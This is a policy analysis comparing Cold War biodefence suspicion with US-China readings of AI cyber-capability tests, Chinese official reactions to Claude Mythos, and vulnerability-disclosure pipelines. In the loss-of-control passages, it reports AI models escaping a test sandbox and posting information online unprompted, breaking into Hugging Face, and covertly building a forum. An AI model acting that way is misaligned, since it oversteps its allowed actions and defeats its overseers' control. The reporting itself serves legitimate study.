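The argument resumed in 2004 over a new research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Its deputy director, George Korch, gave a talk at a pest management workshop with slides that anyone could download, which summarised the planned work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) objected in *Biodefense crossing the line* that such work could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way. Two of the three had long experience of the treaty or of states that broke it, including Richard Spertzel, who had been the United Nations' chief biological weapons inspector in Iraq.

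Tucker added that terrorists were far from able to engineer new pathogens, and that analysts trying to predict a rival's inventions would tend to assume the rival thought as they did. He also said that an insider might steal the results, and that rival governments might see the American work as offensive and copy it, which he called a "biological security dilemma".

Petro and Carus made the opposite case in *Biological threat characterization research* (2005). They argued that officials often had to rely on late or unclear intelligence when deciding which threats to prepare for, and that laboratory data could show which dangers were real. They accepted that the work would need "strict administrative guidelines" to stay within the law (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, 2007).

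A mistake from the Second World War gives both sides some support. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, recounts how American and British planners, who had little solid intelligence, assumed that their enemies had made the same progress they had. According to one estimate, it was "safe to assume" that Germany had gone much further with anthrax. Germany turned out to have no comparable programme, and Japan was dropping plague-infested fleas instead of developing anthrax bombs. By the end of the war the United States had spent over $44 million on biological weapons. Experiments could correct the belief that such weapons were easy to make, but they couldn't show whether Germany was making them.

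The two sides agreed more than this exchange suggests. Tucker would have let the United States recreate an engineered pathogen that another country had already made, if the president approved. Gerald Parker, who ran the government's new programme, said that the programme would not make germs deadlier for "what-if" studies but might have to examine a deadlier germ if validated evidence showed that somebody else had made one. They differed mainly over who should check the work. The Department of Homeland Security used its own officials to review projects before they began. Tucker wanted other agencies and Congress to take part, because an agency's lawyers may feel pressure to approve its projects.

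Tucker's prediction of an arms race has not visibly come true. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen national programmes since 1900. The number running at once peaked at no more than ten in the late 1970s and seems to be lower today. Cross and Carus think most states lost interest because biological weapons have little military use. Their count is only moderate evidence against Tucker, because they also stress that intelligence services seldom detect small programmes.

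### What outsiders can see

In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed some 40 features that distinguish a weapons site from an ordinary one, including guard towers, military staff and air pressure that keeps germs inside. Leitenberg points out that a public health laboratory working on the most dangerous viruses would share some of these features.

Even inspectors who have visited a site can disagree about its purpose. After a United Nations team visited Iraq's Al-Hakam plant in 1991, one member was fairly sure that it made biological weapons, while others thought the evidence was inconclusive. Iraq said the plant made animal feed. United Nations staff were still arguing about it in the autumn of 1994. The suspicious inspector was right, but the United Nations established this only by combining many small pieces of evidence, including Iraq's persistent lies.

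Suspicion can also mislead people. In 2001 a campaign group accused German military researchers of making tularemia bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The resistance genes were ordinary laboratory markers, already in the bacteria when a Swedish laboratory sent them to Germany. Leitenberg had concluded in 1970 that people judge a piece of research largely by what they already know or suspect about the national programme behind it, and admitted that this reasoning is circular.

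Chinese readers of American research seem to have reasoned this way. A writer at a chemical defence institute in Beijing cited a 1998 magazine interview in which a senior Pentagon official supposedly called for research on offensive biological weapons. Leitenberg checked the interview and found no mention of biological weapons research.

The United States drew similar inferences from real Chinese papers. Enemark notes that a 2005 State Department report accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme. The report cited open publications by Chinese military scientists on how bacteria survive in aerosols and how to detect viruses in the air. The American research agenda in Korch's slides also included aerosols.

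### What Moscow believed after 1969

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and NTI's *United States Biological Overview* records that the United States has had no offensive programme since. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Ken Alibek became deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet work. After leaving for the United States, he wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. But he joined the programme only in the mid-1970s, so his memoir is better evidence of what its staff believed than of why Soviet leaders had decided to expand it.

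Soviet officials had some grounds for doubt. Nixon's order still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. In 1970 American officials complained that the army wanted to go on producing virulent new strains to develop defences against them. In 1975 investigators discovered that the CIA had kept small amounts of many germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order to destroy them.

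American intelligence may also have encouraged the doubt deliberately. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American agencies had fed Moscow false reports of a secret biological weapons programme, and that the reports may have spurred on the Soviet programme. Historians know more about a parallel deception over nerve gas, in which an American sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, passed misleading documents to Soviet intelligence.

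The importance of the biological deception is disputed. In their history of the Soviet programme (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas stress the role of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who persuaded Soviet leaders that their country had fallen behind in molecular biology and that the field had military uses. The Soviet programme was also about four decades old by 1969, so the deception can't have started it. The Russian military archives that might settle the question remain closed.

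Soviet officials suspected an American weapons programme that no longer existed, while American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet one. Visits helped to correct both errors. Alibek toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and became convinced that the programme had ended, but he said that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it had not. American and British specialists also visited four Biopreparat sites. According to the National Research Council's *Security Context for the Biological Threat Reduction Program*, talks about opening military sites then went on for months and ended without any visits.

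### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme there. Much of its evidence came from a partnership that the United States and Ukraine had acknowledged for years. Since 2005 the Pentagon had helped Ukrainian laboratories secure dangerous samples and detect outbreaks, as part of a wider effort to stop the spread of Soviet weapons materials and skills. Russia cited the 2005 agreement, contracts with American firms, and research on diseases carried by bats and migratory birds. It also cited an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone.

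The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories protected human and animal health. Governments track diseases in wild birds because birds can carry influenza across borders. A patent doesn't show that a government has built the invention. As the invasion began, Ukraine ordered the destruction of dangerous samples. Russia also published these orders and called the destruction a cover-up. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy such samples to prevent accidental releases. The United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

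The treaty's members held a formal consultative meeting that September. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that they reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit. In October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council and proposed a commission to investigate. On November 2, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

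The vote fits Leonard's remark about extraneous reasons, but it doesn't show whether Russian officials believed their own accusation, which was useful to a government trying to justify an invasion. Published papers and contracts gave Russia material for its case, but they also let other governments see how ordinary most of the work was. Secret records would have been harder for Russia to quote and for the Americans to use in reply.

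### Yearly declarations

The treaty's members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations and expanded them in 1991. Each state should report:

- its highest-security laboratories and its biodefence programme;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- its policy on publishing research and its relevant laws;
- any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946;
- factories that make human vaccines.

Nobody checks the contents of the declarations. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members sent one. Slightly more than half have done so since about 2021, but many of their declarations are not public.

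The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while hiding the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's 1992 declaration admitted to past offensive work but revealed much less than defectors had. The United States left out Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. Leitenberg found that it had also omitted two army aerosol test chambers, of 70 and 155 cubic metres. A draft agreement to strengthen the treaty would have required states to report any such chamber of 5 cubic metres or more.

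That agreement would also have allowed international inspections. The Bush administration had rejected it a few weeks before the three projects became public. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection, but Clarke said it had played no part.

Tucker thought the omissions did particular damage because Washington had presented its declarations as a model for others. In 2022 Russia complained that the United States had not declared its work in Ukraine. There is little sign that the declarations have calmed any government that was already suspicious. Diplomats can use them as a basis for questions, but a hostile reader can treat every gap as proof of concealment.

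### How far AI testing resembles biodefence

A list of AI tests, like Korch's slides, can look like a list of ambitions. Officials could also repeat the wartime mistake that Okutani describes. If an American model proves able to break into a network, they may assume that a Chinese model can too, or that China is preparing to use one that way. If a laboratory publishes most of its tests and someone exposes the ones it held back, it could lose trust, as the United States did.

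Project Jefferson would have created a dangerous germ solely to study it. AI testing looks less threatening in this respect, because a company usually builds a model to sell and then tests what it can do. The two are more alike when evaluators prepare a more dangerous version of the model for testing.

The AI case is more worrying because AI research is more useful to militaries. If Cross and Carus are right, states gave up biological weapons largely because they had little use for them. Intelligence services use hacking tools every day, so a government that fears its rival's AI research has much more reason to copy it.

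Above all, no treaty separates permitted AI work from forbidden AI work. The Biological Weapons Convention is vague, but American lawyers could check projects against it, and it gave other governments grounds to question Russia's claims. With no such treaty for AI, there is nothing for a state to violate, which removes one source of scandal. But a laboratory also has no agreed definition to meet when it calls its hacking tests defensive, and a rival can call them offensive without showing that they broke any rule.

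## How has China read American AI evaluations?

Chinese officers drew lessons from Western AI results years before laboratories began publishing tests of dangerous capabilities. The first result to impress them came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

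### A board game and a hacking contest

The People's Liberation Army usually studies other countries' wars to decide how to modernise, but it also held high-level seminars and symposiums on AlphaGo's Go match, according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017). Its strategists called the match a "great war of man and machine" and concluded that AI could one day help to command troops. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to change how units were equipped and how they fought. Some writers thought combat would become so fast that waiting for human decisions would be a handicap.

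The strategists concluded a lot from a game in which players can see the whole board and the rules never change, since a commander in war has to guess where the enemy is. They were asking what a program like AlphaGo could do for an army, and Kania reports no suspicion among them about why Google had built it. The civilian authorities may have been warier. Censors forbade websites to stream AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie live, possibly because Google had left the Chinese market in 2010 after disputes over censorship and hacking.

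China's Internet Plus plan listed AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In July 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", which probably overstates their influence, given the 2015 plan.

The Cyber Grand Challenge gave Chinese institutions something they could copy directly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack its opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against teams of human hackers and came last.

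China held its first Robot Hacking Game the following year. In the CSET report *Robot Hacking Games*, Dakota Cary counted seven such contests by 2021 and found that the army was playing a growing part in hosting them. The Pentagon had paid for the original American contest, so the American state's interest in the technology was plain. But the copying doesn't show what the Chinese organisers thought the Americans would do with it, because a government that only wanted safer software would also have had good reason to hold the same contest.

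### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

Unlike AlphaGo and the machines in Las Vegas, Claude Mythos Preview threatened something China was using, because it found flaws in software that runs all over the world. One had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to play video. According to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from the American newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic said in its announcement of April 7, 2026 that it hadn't deliberately trained some of the model's hacking skills, which had emerged as the model improved in general.

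A careful foreign reader could conclude from this that the skills were weak evidence that Anthropic had set out to build a weapon, and that Chinese models would probably gain the same skills as they got better at programming.

Anthropic also disclosed a problem with control. In one test, testers asked the model to try to escape from a restricted environment. It escaped, and it also put information on the open internet without being asked. The announcement therefore contained evidence of both a capability that a rival might fear and a danger to the model's owners.

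The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

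The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the machinery. A Chinese official responsible for a power grid would have learned that the model was better than its predecessors, but not how much danger the grid was in.

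Anthropic named 11 partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for using Mythos in defence: the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Cisco, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay. None of the named partners was Chinese, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

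The exclusion mattered less for open-source software such as FFmpeg, because programmers publish their fixes and anyone in China can install them. But the partners could find flaws and prepare for them before the fixes came out, and they could search their own private code with a tool that Chinese companies didn't have.

### A laboratory at odds with its government

In early 2026, Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon because it would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the government banned federal agencies from using its tools. Anthropic went to court over the ban, as The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* notes. The dispute is evidence against an assumption a foreign analyst might make, that Anthropic was acting for the American state.

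On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order changed little in practice for Chinese companies, which were already shut out, but it showed that Washington could decide which foreigners got access, whatever Anthropic wanted.

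The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), observed that the American military had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran while the Pentagon was calling a leading AI company a risk. Zhou Li saw this as a deep contradiction within the American government over who controls AI. Zhou Li also mentioned that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government.

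In Kot's terms, the quarrel suggests that American AI companies have some independence from the state, while the June order and Bessent's idea suggest that they may be losing it. An analyst in Beijing who considered only the quarrel, or only the order and Bessent's idea, would misunderstand the relationship.

Anthropic is not neutral towards China, even though it is independent of the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has called the Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. So a Chinese reader could accept that the company and the Pentagon disagree about surveillance and weapons, but still doubt that they disagree about China.

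### The first readers: journalists, a security researcher and market analysts

Few Chinese technology writers doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. ChinaTalk describes their mood in April as slightly grudging respect, even though Chinese users sometimes call Claude "anti-China AI". The writers were mostly interested in why Anthropic was holding the model back, and the motives they considered were commercial.

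In a sympathetic article published by GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, a pseudonymous author argued that Anthropic had to disclose the threat so that defenders would act, but that releasing the model itself could set off a catastrophe. The author thought nobody could yet know whether this judgement was correct.

GeekPark's sister publication, Founder Park, was less charitable. One of its writers imagined Amodei announcing that "evil nations and organizations" would have the same capability within a year, and that Mythos would meanwhile protect any upright company that shared Anthropic's values and paid enough. The writer called this collecting protection money. The satire reflected a worry about competition. Companies that are behind can learn from a leading model by using it, or by distilling it, which means training their own model on its answers. They can do neither if the best models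 are never sold to the public. Founder Park didn't name China in this argument, but most of the open laboratories it described are Chinese.

The technology blog Cyber Zen Heart took the middle position that Anthropic was sincerely worried and was also using the model's reputation to raise prices before going public.

A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that, if Anthropic's technical report was true, half the people working in internet security should jump into a river. Wen'an then explained that this was hyperbole, and that the published flaws wouldn't let anyone empty people's payment accounts. Wen'an was more concerned that serious attacks, which had always needed at least one person who understood the work, might soon be possible without one. Wen'an approved of Glasswing because large companies could use it to check their own systems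 before criminals got similar tools.

The sharpest criticism came from China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm. They pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices depend on much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing's members would learn about these flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese suppliers would have to find and repair them unaided, leaving their customers exposed for longer. The analysts also expected attacks by foreign states and criminals to become more varied, more efficient and harder to detect as such models spread.

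IDC's analysts complained about who received the help. An analyst could accept that Glasswing was purely defensive and still object that it defended one side first. In the worked example of how a suspicious state updates its beliefs, excluding the rival raised suspicion more than publishing the tests lowered it. The IDC analysts' response is at least consistent with that, but they also had a commercial reason to stress the gap, because IDC advises companies that sell security products.

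These reactions can't represent Chinese opinion as a whole, because an American newsletter chose them for English-speaking readers. Its editors drafted the translations with Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and then corrected them. The reactions do show that people in China who read the same announcement in the same month could see it as a sales strategy, a reasonable precaution or a threat to national infrastructure.

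### What Chinese officials and state media made of it

State media at first treated Mythos as a problem for everyone. On July 15, the official news agency Xinhua published *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("The world urgently needs to speed up improvement of AI governance"). Xinhua described the model's ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways of attacking them, which it said had caused concern in finance and technology. It argued for global rules by citing Mythos alongside OpenClaw, an AI agent popular in China that had leaked sensitive data, and a warning from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. It criticised a few developed countries for building technical barriers, but it didn't describe Mythos as an American weapon.

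Officials were more worried in private. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials feared Mythos and similar models could be used as offensive weapons. According to The Standard's summary, Bloomberg's sources also said the officials questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes. The IDC analysts had made the same complaint in April, but the officials were in a position to act on it.

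The Bloomberg account depends on anonymous sources, who spoke shortly before a summit at which both governments wanted something. Officials who hoped for access, or for concessions on export controls, had a reason to make their anxiety known. It is also impossible to tell whether these officials became more alarmed between April and August or had been alarmed all along. The June export controls may have worried Beijing as much as the test results did.

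Some figures had also changed meaning as they circulated. The Next Web supported its account of the officials' fears with an assessment that Mythos had written working attack code on the first attempt more than 83% of the time. That number probably comes from the 83.1% Anthropic reported for the model on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Reproducing a described flaw is much easier than finding a new one and using it to break into a defended system.

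On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the concern in a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the article's title, roughly "Build a comprehensive AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". Chen opened by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between great powers. He then listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ reproduced at length.

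| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Faked videos, automated commenters and mass-produced rumours | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyber attack and defence | Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations that can find flaws in bulk |
| Theft and leaks of secrets | AI tools that gather data; Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign products | Foreign spy agencies and careless people at home |
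| Monopoly | Blacklists, technology controls and closed models | Countries that invoke national security to protect their lead |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
| Warfare | AI's role in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | Whoever gains the advantage on the battlefield |

The two American models appear only in the passage on cyber attack and defence, where Chen presented them as signs of a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industry and AI systems fight each other. In one sentence, Chen moved from models released by "American technology companies" to the abilities of "some countries and organisations", and then to the risk for China's critical infrastructure. The sentence does not explain how a company's product becomes a country's capability. A reader could infer the link from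 the June export controls or simply assume it.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, found no example of an attack in Chen's article. Chen also did not mention China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

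Chen's estimate of what the models could do was fairly ordinary, as other governments had reached similar conclusions. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries that includes the United States, had warned in June that leading AI models could transform cyber operations within months. Martin writes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September, but attacks had not risen in proportion. The article was unusual because a spy chief had named two commercial products from a rival country.

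Chen's position is another reason to read the article cautiously. A security minister who describes six serious risks is making a case for the ministry's work, and the journal's readers include the officials who divide responsibility for AI. The concern may still be sincere, but the article is partly an argument within the Chinese government about who should respond.

### Accusations of misuse

American laboratories also publish reports about people who abuse their models, and in some of these they accuse Chinese users. A Chinese official reading one of those accusations is in a different position from one reading a report on test scores, because the accusation describes China as the attacker.

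In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented results and the hackers had to check them. In September 2026, days before Chen's article appeared, the company described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude for what Anthropic called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group found several zero-days in a major security product. Martin recounts that Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic's September report also described misuse by people linked to Russia.

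Amodei has also accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training its models on Claude's answers. In July Bessent suggested sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property this way, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that reportedly rivalled the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry responded that it would take "all necessary measures".

A report of misuse can lead to a denial or a threat of retaliation even when it contains useful technical information. The Hunan case was in effect a test of Claude outside the laboratory, and the result was worrying. Two students had helped find unknown flaws in a real security product, much as Wen'an had feared in April. A Chinese official who dismissed the report as an attack on China would overlook that result.

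The report also showed how much an AI company can learn about its users. Anthropic had followed the group's use of Claude closely enough to identify a university. The Hunan report is good evidence for Chen's third risk, that Chinese people reveal sensitive information by using foreign AI products, though the extracts from Chen's article don't mention the report.

### Loss of control

Chinese institutions have been readier to treat findings about loss of control as evidence of a shared danger. On September 14, the day after Chen's article, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance guidance, which covers autonomous agents and robots and lists loss of control as a core risk. Three days later Chen's ministry, which had just named two American models as a risk to infrastructure, also warned about AI acting on its own. It gave details of a case under a headline about an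 AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", in 中新网's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026).

*Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published the strongest statement in November. An essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The essay groups this danger with faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan argues that all of these dangers cross borders quickly and that no single country can contain them.

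Qing Yuan didn't say which models had shown the signs of escape. By then American laboratories had published several examples, including the Mythos test and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so their disclosures are a likely source. If so, an American company's published finding about its own failure appeared in an authoritative Chinese text without any blame for the company or its government.

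In the essay, Qing Yuan also says that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict the limits of advanced agents that keep improving. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart had reached much the same view of American tests. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation will not reassure a Chinese official who agrees with them.

Qing Yuan acknowledges a shared danger, but later in the essay accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that this has destroyed the trust great powers would need to control military AI or assess risks together. Qing Yuan also complains that countries report software flaws under incompatible rules, and that in 2026 the same flaws in widely used open models hurt companies in dozens of countries because information didn't reach them in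 time. IDC's analysts had made a narrower version of this complaint about Glasswing.

A shorter version that the journal put online on November 27 keeps the warning about human survival but leaves out the passage on export controls, so it reads as much less hostile.

The gentler treatment of loss of control has more than one explanation. The danger is different, since a model that escapes its developers threatens them first, and a rival gains little by acquiring one. But the idea of a shared danger also helps Chinese diplomacy, because it supports Beijing's call for governance through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, and makes American export controls look selfish. President Xi Jinping combined the two themes in a speech on July 17. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and control") quotes him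 as saying that AI must always remain under human control, and that countries should together oppose placing one country's security above that of others.

It is also unclear how far the essay reflects the leadership's views. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may mistake the essay for the journal's own view, and notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Its practical proposals are modest. Qing Yuan suggests starting with uncontroversial subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there.

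### What China did next

The clearest defensive response came from 360, one of China's largest security companies. On June 24 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, announced an automated system that detects and responds to attacks, and an alliance to share AI security tools with important companies and critical infrastructure. The first members included makers of Chinese processors and operating systems. He presented the alliance as an answer to Glasswing, arguing that the Americans had used Mythos to protect their own infrastructure and that China could not wait for disaster before doing the same, according to 网易智能's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026).

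At the same event, Zhou Hongyi said China must have its own Mythos. 360 had built Tulongfeng, an agent that searches for software flaws, and said it matched Mythos at this task. 新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) carried the speech under a title about creating a Chinese version of Mythos. 360 organised several agents around existing models, a database of known flaws and its own specialists' experience, rather than copying Anthropic's method, which in this account relies on a very powerful model and a great deal of computing.

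360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The others may have been awaiting confirmation, but the total alone doesn't establish that the agent is as good as Mythos. The total also suggests that 360 began the project before Anthropic's disclosure, because only 11 weeks had passed since April 7 and building the agent would have taken some of that time. Mythos may have influenced 360's marketing more than its research plans.

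It is hard to tell how much of China's response to Mythos was defence and how much was imitation. An agent that finds flaws so that Chinese companies can repair them is a defensive tool, as Zhou Hongyi described it, but it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Chinese readers had the same concern about Mythos. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and elite state universities as building both defensive and offensive capabilities, with teams of AI agents and newly trained specialists.

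The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, citing a new model from Zhipu, according to TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌* (2026). Zhou Li later celebrated a score of 84.5 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on a CyberGym test, ahead of both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, a successor to the April model. CyberGym is also the likely source of the 83% score that made Mythos sound so dangerous. The American model's score was treated as evidence of a threat to infrastructure, while the Chinese model's slightly higher score was treated as evidence of national progress.

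This fits what Ding calls pursuit, in which a competitor speeds up its research after a warning, but doesn't prove it happened. Zhipu was competing with American laboratories before April, and a company can't train a leading model from scratch in a few weeks. Proof would require a project that a Chinese laboratory started, enlarged or brought forward because of Mythos. Zhou Hongyi's speech comes close to such evidence, but it was also a product launch.

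The Chinese government was more cautious than the companies. According to Bloomberg's sources, it had no immediate plan in August to act against Anthropic or any other American AI developer. But officials were drafting options, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. Beijing had retaliated in this way in June, when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a blacklist of firms with alleged military links.

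Sanctions on Anthropic would mainly have been a signal, since the company does no business in China and would have lost little. The officials intended to impose them only if Washington first punished Chinese AI companies, not in response to another alarming test result.

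## How does the United States read Chinese AI research and testing?

American suspicion of Chinese security research predates current AI models. Much of it concerns a regulation that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is or publish code that shows how to exploit it.

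### The 48-hour rule

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the rule aims to prevent leaks and explicitly supports telling software makers directly, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025). Much of the rule's text fits that purpose and resembles the Western practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing later. But under the Chinese rule, the government also learns about the flaw while attackers can still use it.

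Many American analysts read the rule as a supply line for spies. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced the route that a reported flaw takes:

1. The company enters it in the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry passes it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for cyber emergencies.
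3. CNCERT/CC shares the contents of its own database with partner organisations, so that they can protect their customers.
4. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the flaws, but the evidence that it uses them is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent if they ignored such a resource, but they don't trace any particular flaw from the industry ministry's database to an attack. They cite Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022*, which found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the rise a likely result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too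 little to establish a trend.

Cary and Del Rosso also noticed that CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems published only ten in 2022, down from a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. If the ministry had been telling the makers about flaws, the makers would have repaired them and the database could have listed them. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule said it received no reports in return about flaws that others had found in its products. A backlog at a new bureaucracy might produce the same pattern, and they did find signs of rivalry between the agencies.

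The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database of software flaws. In 2017 Recorded Future found evidence that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The ministry then removed the historical data from the site. By 2023 it required 151 private companies to supply it with flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that these companies must provide at least 1,955 a year.

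Even so, they accept that the 2021 rule could help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see all the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a fix exists, which would be a significant advantage over the American system. Spies and defenders would both benefit from the database, so its existence doesn't show which of them the rule was written for.

American agencies also keep some flaws secret, although American law doesn't require companies to report flaws to the government. Cary and Del Rosso advised against copying China's system and wanted flaws validated and published faster. A later Atlantic Council report took a more competitive view. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) summarises the report's advice that the United States strengthen its own development of exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws.

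### The Tianfu Cup

In 2017 China stopped its security researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for demonstrating software flaws that the makers then fixed. That year the chief executive of 360, the security company that later built the Tulongfeng agent, called such flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Chinese organisers first held their own contest, the Tianfu Cup, in November 2018.

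Qixun Zhao, a researcher at 360, won the top prize for a way to take control of an iPhone through its web browser. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that, according to American intelligence, hackers working for the Chinese government had used the method before the fix to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the government has detained in large numbers. Zhao denied any involvement.

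In this case, a particular flaw went from a Chinese research event to a spying operation, an example missing from Cary and Del Rosso's report. The case doesn't establish how the hackers obtained the method, but documents later leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, offer a clue. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied them, told Insurance Journal that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a Chinese ministry. American prosecutors charged several i-Soon employees in March 2025 with hacking for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

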